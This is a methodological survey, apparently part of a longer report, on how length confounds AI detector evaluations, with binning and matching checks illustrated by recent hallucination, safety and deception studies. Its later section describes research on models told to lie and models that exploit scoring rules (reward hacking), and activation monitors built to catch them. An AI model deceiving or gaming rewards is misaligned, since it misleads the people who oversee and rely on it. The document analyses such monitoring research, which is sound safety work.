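Random bins are good at catching errors in how software handles one-class bins. Suppose a program gives these bins an AUC of 0.5 and weights every bin by its number of cases. In the running example, about 36% of 100 random bins of 20 transcripts would have no positives. The length-only detector's AUC would fall from 0.71 to about 0.64, even though the bins are unrelated to length. Without this check, an analyst using real bins could mistake part of the fall for an effect of length. Random bins can't detect residual confounding, so the placebo detector is still needed.

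### Checking the features behind a learned baseline

When the baseline is a predicted risk, balance on the risk doesn't guarantee balance on the features that went into it. Austin simulated a treatment whose probability depended on two covariates and their product, then matched people using a model that left out the product. The estimated propensity scores had almost identical distributions in the two groups, and each covariate had a standardised difference of 0.04. But the standardised difference for the product was 0.45, and a treatment with no effect appeared to have an effect of 0.35. Including the product in the model reduced its standardised difference to 0.05 and the apparent effect to 0.02.

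A risk model for deception could fail in the same way if long transcripts full of code were especially likely to be deceptive and the model ignored that combination. The problem would be hard to detect from the model's overall AUC. In Austin's simulation, leaving out the product term lowered the AUC only from 0.83 to 0.81. One should therefore check that each feature is balanced within the bins, along with squares and products of the most important features.

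One can also fit a new model after binning or matching to predict the label from the features. Rubin did this for 3,510 male smokers matched with men who had never smoked. The matched groups differed by 0.08 standard deviations on the original propensity score, but by 0.39 on a score refitted to the matched men. Dividing the men into ten subclasses of the new score reduced this difference to 0.07.

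The difference of 0.39 probably overstates the imbalance. The model had 146 covariates, and overfitting would produce a difference of about 0.3 even if groups of this size were perfectly balanced. A better check is to test the refitted model on transcripts it wasn't trained on. If the groups are balanced, its stratified AUC should be close to 0.5.

Formal tests of many features at once can also be unreliable. In simulations with 100 households and 38 degrees of freedom, Hansen and Bowers found that a standard test based on logistic regression wrongly rejected balance almost 40% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Their own test, which combines the differences in all the features' means and allows for correlations between them, did so about 1% of the time.

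### What to do when a bin fails

Researchers can change the bins and repeat these checks as often as they like, but they should run the placebo fitted to the detector's scores only after the bins are final.

The simplest remedy is to split the bin. In the running example, the positives in the top bin were 0.30 standard deviations longer than the negatives. The table divides that bin into four.

| Log length | Positives | Negatives | Standardised mean difference |
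|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 to 1.28 | 17 | 190 | 0.02 |
| 1.28 to 1.84 | 19 | 128 | 0.03 |
| 1.84 to 2.50 | 13 | 51 | 0.03 |
| Above 2.50 | 7 | 12 | 0.12 |

Weighting the bins by positives reduces the difference to about 0.035. The last bin contributes about 40% of this, more than any other bin, and has too few negatives to divide much further.

Moving a bin edge sometimes works better than adding one. Suppose a bin runs from 400 to 600 tokens, with its positives near 590 and its negatives near 420. The next bin has many negatives near 610. Moving the edge from 600 down to 500 puts the positives with negatives of almost the same length.

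If neither change is enough, one can adjust for length inside the bin with a regression, as described earlier. Austin likewise suggests regression for small samples that remain somewhat imbalanced despite every effort to improve the matching. The adjustment works only if the bin has negatives across the range of the positives' lengths.

Where it doesn't, the analyst should report that the classes don't overlap. Rubin warns that conclusions about treated people outside the range of the controls require "heroic modeling assumptions". In one database, Rekkas and colleagues withheld their results for patients with a heart attack risk above 1.5%, because the two treatment groups barely overlapped and remained unbalanced after stratification. In the running example, an analyst who distrusts the last bin could leave it out and state that the AUC covers 93 of the 100 positives and no texts whose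 length is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the negatives' mean.

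## How have recent detector evaluations chosen their length bins?

Several evaluations from 2026 checked whether length explained a detector's results, most often by dividing the texts by length into four or five groups of equal size. That many groups is enough to rule out length as the explanation when the detector has an AUC of 0.95 within every group. Moderate AUCs are harder to interpret, and some of the designs don't measure how well the detector separates texts of equal length.

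### Five length groups on RAGTruth

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* tested 46 measures of a language model's uncertainty as hallucination detectors. Its length check, one of the more complete, used RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators marked the parts of each response that the supplied documents don't support. The study took 1,959 responses from each of three models and split each model's responses by token count into five groups of about 390, keeping responses with the same count together.

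Depending on the model, 57% to 67% of responses contained a hallucination, so positives were plentiful. For Llama 2 13B, the hallucination rates reported earlier imply about 106 positives in the shortest group and 333 in the longest, with only about 59 negatives in the longest. The AUC of a detector that performs at chance would have a standard error of 0.03 in the shortest group and 0.04 in the longest, so each group's AUC is precise enough to interpret separately.

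The study also reported the AUC of length itself, which shows how well the groups worked.

| Score | Model | AUC over all responses | AUC within length groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | All three | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.54 to 0.57 on average |
| Sequence probability | Mistral 7B | 0.76 | Between 0.64 and 0.75 |
| Sequence probability | Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | Near or below 0.5 |
| Attention score | Llama 2 13B | 0.69 | 0.50 to 0.77 |

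Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so longer responses tend to score as less certain. On Llama 2 13B, this seems to explain the score's overall AUC of 0.63, because it does no better than chance among responses of similar length. On Mistral, its lowest AUC in any length group is 0.64. The remaining length differences within groups are unlikely to explain that, because length alone has an average AUC of at most 0.57.

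The attention score's AUC rose with length on Llama 2 13B, but not on Mistral. This score adds a term for every token in the prompt and the response. The groups hold only response length constant, so if hallucinations are more common with long source documents, some of the 0.77 could reflect document length.

The study acknowledges that length still varies somewhat within its groups, but it had enough data to make them narrower. With twenty groups for Llama 2 13B, each would have held an average of about 55 positives and 42 negatives.

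The study left out two other datasets because many responses had reached the limit on output length. In LongWiki, 99.45% of Llama 2 13B's responses reached the 256-token limit, and length had an AUC of 0.50, so there was little to adjust for. The exclusion of NonExistentRefusal, which tests whether a model declines to answer questions about things that don't exist, matters more. Length alone had an AUC of 0.87 there for Llama 2 13B, probably because refusals are short, and the attention score also had 0.87. The responses couldn't be split into five equal groups, but one group for those at the limit and a few narrow groups below it might have shown whether the attention score added anything beyond length.

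### When the shortest texts aren't the safest

Wang and Li also divided their chest radiograph outputs into fifths by length, in their case to show how the hallucination rate changes with length. The rates, from the shortest fifth to the longest, were 59%, 35%, 75%, 93% and 97%. The rate in the shortest fifth is high because one model, BiomedCLIP, wrote short outputs that were often wrong.

As in the earlier example of medium-length texts, the AUC of length therefore understates how well a detector could do using length alone. If we knew only which fifth each output belonged to, ranking the fifths by length would give an AUC of 0.77, while ranking them by hallucination rate would give 0.81. Binning each model's outputs separately would remove the part of this problem caused by mixing models.

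### Quartiles and the longest tenth

In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) tested a detector for AI agents that issue commands to other software, for example to book a flight. Their Latent Critic is a small add-on that reads a language model's internal states and flags details the user never gave, such as an invented travel date. They compared it with an External Judge, a separate model of similar size that reads only the text.

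One evaluation divided 303 commands into quartiles by character count and also reported results for the longest tenth. The counts below are calculated from the share of positives in each group. Positives here include calls to the wrong tool.

| Characters | Positives | Negatives | AUC of the Critic | AUC of the Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 89 | 34 | 42 | 0.966 | 0.894 |
| 90 to 127 | 45 | 29 | 0.965 | 0.926 |
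| 128 to 173 | 45 | 32 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| 174 to 853 | 53 | 23 | 0.955 | 0.903 |
| 292 or more | 20 | 11 | 0.865 | 0.803 |

The paper doesn't report an AUC for length, but its counts suggest that knowing only a command's length quartile would give an AUC of roughly 0.59, which makes length a weak baseline here. Length would have to separate the classes almost perfectly within each quartile to explain the Critic's results, so the Critic is clearly measuring something else.

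It is less certain that the Critic beats the Judge at every length. In the longest tenth, the gap between them is 0.062, which is smaller than the bootstrap standard deviation for either the Critic (0.080) or the Judge (0.106). Vijayvargiya and Lokesh say that 31 cases are too few to resolve this comparison. Those cases also belong to the top quartile, so the last row isn't separate evidence.

No single quartile is conclusive either, but the average across quartiles, weighted by the number of positives in each, is 0.966 for the Critic and 0.924 for the Judge. The difference of 0.042 is about twice its standard error if we treat the two estimates as independent. Because both detectors scored the same commands, a paired comparison would probably be more precise.

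The top quartile is much wider than the others, with its longest command almost five times the length of its shortest. Splitting it at 292 characters would have given groups of 45 and 31 commands, each with less variation in length.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh also report that the Critic's errors barely correlate with any output feature they examined (at most 0.091 in absolute value), whereas the Judge's errors correlate with argument length at 0.173. These correlations are weak evidence about confounding, because a detector that measured only length would wrongly flag long negatives and miss short positives, so its errors might not correlate with length at all.

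### Matching within word-count bins

In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) used word-count bins to build the test set instead of dividing up the results. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from passages found by a search. Four models answered questions from two datasets. To make the positives, they prompted a model to introduce an unsupported detail, such as a changed name or date, and kept the answer if a judge model agreed that the passages didn't support it. They then matched positives and negatives within each bin.

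The matched sets had between 746 and 2,208 answers, and the typical negative was 25 to 31 words long. The paper gives no bin width, but it reports that after matching, length predicted the label with an AUC between 0.500 and 0.530 in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Perplexity (the answer's improbability per token) had AUCs from 0.81 to 0.91, which are too high for length to explain in sets this well balanced.

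Even after the matching, the classes differ in how they were produced. The model wrote the negatives normally, but the positives contain a change it made only because the prompt asked for one. Perplexity may partly detect words the model would not have chosen itself, which would be less useful for hallucinations that arise naturally.

Perplexity did much worse on 875 question-answering responses from RAGTruth, where the hallucinations occurred naturally. Its AUC ranged from 0.515 to 0.615 across the four scoring models, with a mean of 0.584. Ansari and Agrahari take the above-chance results as evidence that their main finding isn't an artefact of the edits, but they describe length matching only for the edited answers. Length alone had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.75 in the larger RAGTruth comparison above, so it may do at least as well as perplexity here.

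Some of the other samples were too small for any length control. When the models received only one retrieved passage, one combination had 93 unsupported answers and only seven supported ones, which could not have covered the same range of lengths. Perplexity had an AUC of 0.200 on that sample, with a 95% interval from 0.069 to 0.398.

### Recall and false alarms by length

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, introduced a detector that watches a model's internal activations while it writes and raises an alarm if the response seems harmful. At each token the detector estimates a new risk q, and the total risk after t tokens is

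R = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_t)

This total can never fall, so longer responses have more chances to trigger an alarm. If q were 0.001 at every token regardless of the text, the total would pass the alarm threshold of 0.5 after 693 tokens, and the detector would flag only responses that reached that length.

Garg and colleagues compared TRACE with Kelp, an earlier detector of the same kind, at different response lengths, using responses from three models on two safety datasets. They split the harmful responses into fifths by length and measured recall, the share each detector caught. They split the safe responses into fifths separately and measured false alarms.

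TRACE had higher recall than Kelp in 24 of 30 comparisons, which covered three models, two datasets and five length groups, and tied in two. Its false-alarm rate was lower in 11, equal in 11 and higher in eight. On S-Eval, one of the two datasets, most false alarms from both detectors came from the longest fifth of safe responses. An overall false-alarm rate would have hidden this concentration, which matters to anyone whose users often request long answers.

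The individual comparisons are fairly noisy. For one model and dataset, the test set had 284 harmful and 1,441 safe responses, or about 57 and 288 in each fifth. With recall near 90%, the 95% confidence interval for 57 harmful responses is about ±8 percentage points.

This design doesn't show whether either detector separates harmful from safe responses of equal length, because each fifth covers different lengths in the two classes. In the earlier example of separate sorting, the third fifth held a positive of length 400 and a negative of length 300. A detector that flagged every text longer than 350 would have perfect recall and no false alarms in that fifth. Garg and colleagues avoid the worst mistake, which would be to combine the two sets of groups into an AUC. If they had used the same edges for both classes, they could have reported a within-bin AUC as well as recall and false alarms.

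*Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) tested a detector of hallucinations in financial question answering, measuring only recall. It divided the hallucinations into quartiles by the length of the supplied context, and again by question length. The detector missed 19% to 24% of the hallucinations in each quartile. The paper concludes that input length is not informative for the detector.

That conclusion holds for recall, but recall doesn't measure whether the detector can distinguish hallucinations from correct answers. A detector that flagged 80% of answers at random would also miss about 20% of hallucinations in every quartile.

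The researchers also tested whether input length differed between nine types of hallucination and found no significant difference. But they had used each of 454 questions to try to produce all nine types, so the types were bound to have similar question lengths. Checking for confounding by length would require comparing the input lengths of hallucinations and correct answers.

### Keeping only the middle half

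The open-source package eval_toolkit uses one wide bin, which contains the texts between the 25th and 75th percentiles of length. It calculates the area under the precision–recall curve for all texts and for this bin. If the area is more than 0.05 lower for the bin than for all texts, the package warns that the detector may be exploiting length.

Keeping only the middle half of the texts by length removes the open-ended tails, but that half can still cover a wide range. In the running example it spans 1.38 standard deviations, so if each standard deviation doubles the length, the longest remaining text is 2.6 times as long as the shortest. Within this range, length still has an AUC of 0.61 and the length-only detector has 0.55, about the same as with five bins. But only 34 of the 100 positives are left, so the standard error rises from 0.03 to 0.05.

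The area under a precision–recall curve also depends on how common positives are. For a useless detector, this area is about equal to the share of positives, whereas the AUC is always 0.5. In the running example, the share of positives falls from 5% overall to 3.4% in the middle half because the longest texts contain so many of the positives.

Suppose a detector flags 80% of positives and 20% of negatives at every length. Over all 2,000 transcripts, it flags 80 positives and 380 negatives, so its precision is 17%. In the middle half, it flags about 27 positives and 193 negatives, so its precision is 12%. The detector works equally well in both sets, but its precision is lower in the middle half because negatives make up a larger share of it.

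This alone can trigger the warning. A detector with an AUC of 0.86 at every length, and no dependence on length, would have a precision–recall area of about 0.33 over all transcripts and 0.27 in the middle half. The drop of about 0.06 exceeds the limit.

The rule fails badly on the example data in the package's documentation. The example code generates 500 texts, about 30% of them positive. The negatives have lengths from 20 to 99 and the positives from 100 to 179, so the classes don't overlap. The middle half contains roughly 225 negatives and 25 positives. A detector that returned the length would have an area of 1 both overall and in the middle half, so it would trigger no warning. Random scores would have an area of about 0.30 overall and 0.10 in the middle half. That drop of 0.20 would trigger the warning, because the documentation describes a drop of 0.10 or more as almost always a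 sign that the detector is exploiting the confounder, which in this example is length.

The documentation treats the warning as a reason to investigate, not a conclusion, and recommends confidence intervals for the drop. Replacing the precision–recall area with ROC AUC would remove the effect of the changed share of positives, but the evaluation would still need to check how well length alone performs within the wide bin.

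### Tests of deception and reward hacking

Length can also be controlled when generating the data. *Rift* (2026) tested a signature of deception in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The signature is a measure of rank calculated from the model's internal activations, and it tends to rise with text length. The prompts that told the model to lie were longer than the honest ones, so the researchers padded the shorter prompt in each of 20 pairs with meaningless filler until the token counts matched.

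The measure averaged 0.160 for honest prompts and 0.238 for lying ones. Padding raised the honest average to 0.179, which closed about a quarter of the gap. The lying prompt still had the higher value in all 20 pairs, and the AUC remained 1.

Padding the honest prompts with filler to the same token count as the lying prompts is equivalent to using a bin of zero width, so token count can't explain the remaining difference. The paper attributes that difference to deception, but the lying prompts also contained role-play instructions, and the padded honest prompts had nothing similar. Honest prompts with role-play instructions of the same length would be a better comparison.

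*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) studied models that exploit a scoring rule instead of doing the task properly. It instructed them to reason for about 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens before answering, and a monitor read their internal activations as they reasoned. Comparing dishonest and honest answers at one setting removes much of the variation in length. But the settings are only approximate, so dishonest reasoning could still run longer than honest reasoning at the same setting. Binning the actual token counts within each setting would check for this.

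### The cases compared

The table covers the designs above that use length groups or equal lengths to assess a detector.

| Source | How it controls length | Positives per group | AUC of length afterwards | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* | Five equal groups | About 106 to 333 in the end groups, for one model | 0.54 to 0.57 | Separation at similar length |
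| Vijayvargiya and Lokesh | Quartiles and the longest tenth | 34 to 53 in the quartiles, 20 in the longest tenth | Not reported | Separation at similar length |
| Ansari and Agrahari | Matching within word-count bins | Not reported | 0.50 to 0.53 | Separation in a matched sample |
| Garg and colleagues | Fifths, each class sorted separately | About 57 for one model and dataset | Not reported | Recall and false alarms by length |
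| *Beyond Binary Detection* | Quartiles of input length, positives only | Not reported | Not applicable | Recall by input length |
| eval_toolkit | Middle half of lengths | At least 10 | Not reported | Drop in precision–recall area |
| *Rift* | Padding to equal length | 20 in total | 0.50 by design | Separation at equal length |

Only two of these seven sources measured how well length still separated the classes after grouping or matching. This check matters most for detectors with moderate AUCs, such as those on RAGTruth, where a few hundredths of leftover length signal could change the conclusion. None of the seven sources grouped cases by a predicted risk that combines length with other features.

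The same number of groups can also leave much more length signal on some tasks than on others. Althoubi, who regressed length out instead of binning, found that length had AUCs of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Five groups might be adequate when length has an AUC near 0.52, but they would leave a lot of confounding when it is near 0.97.
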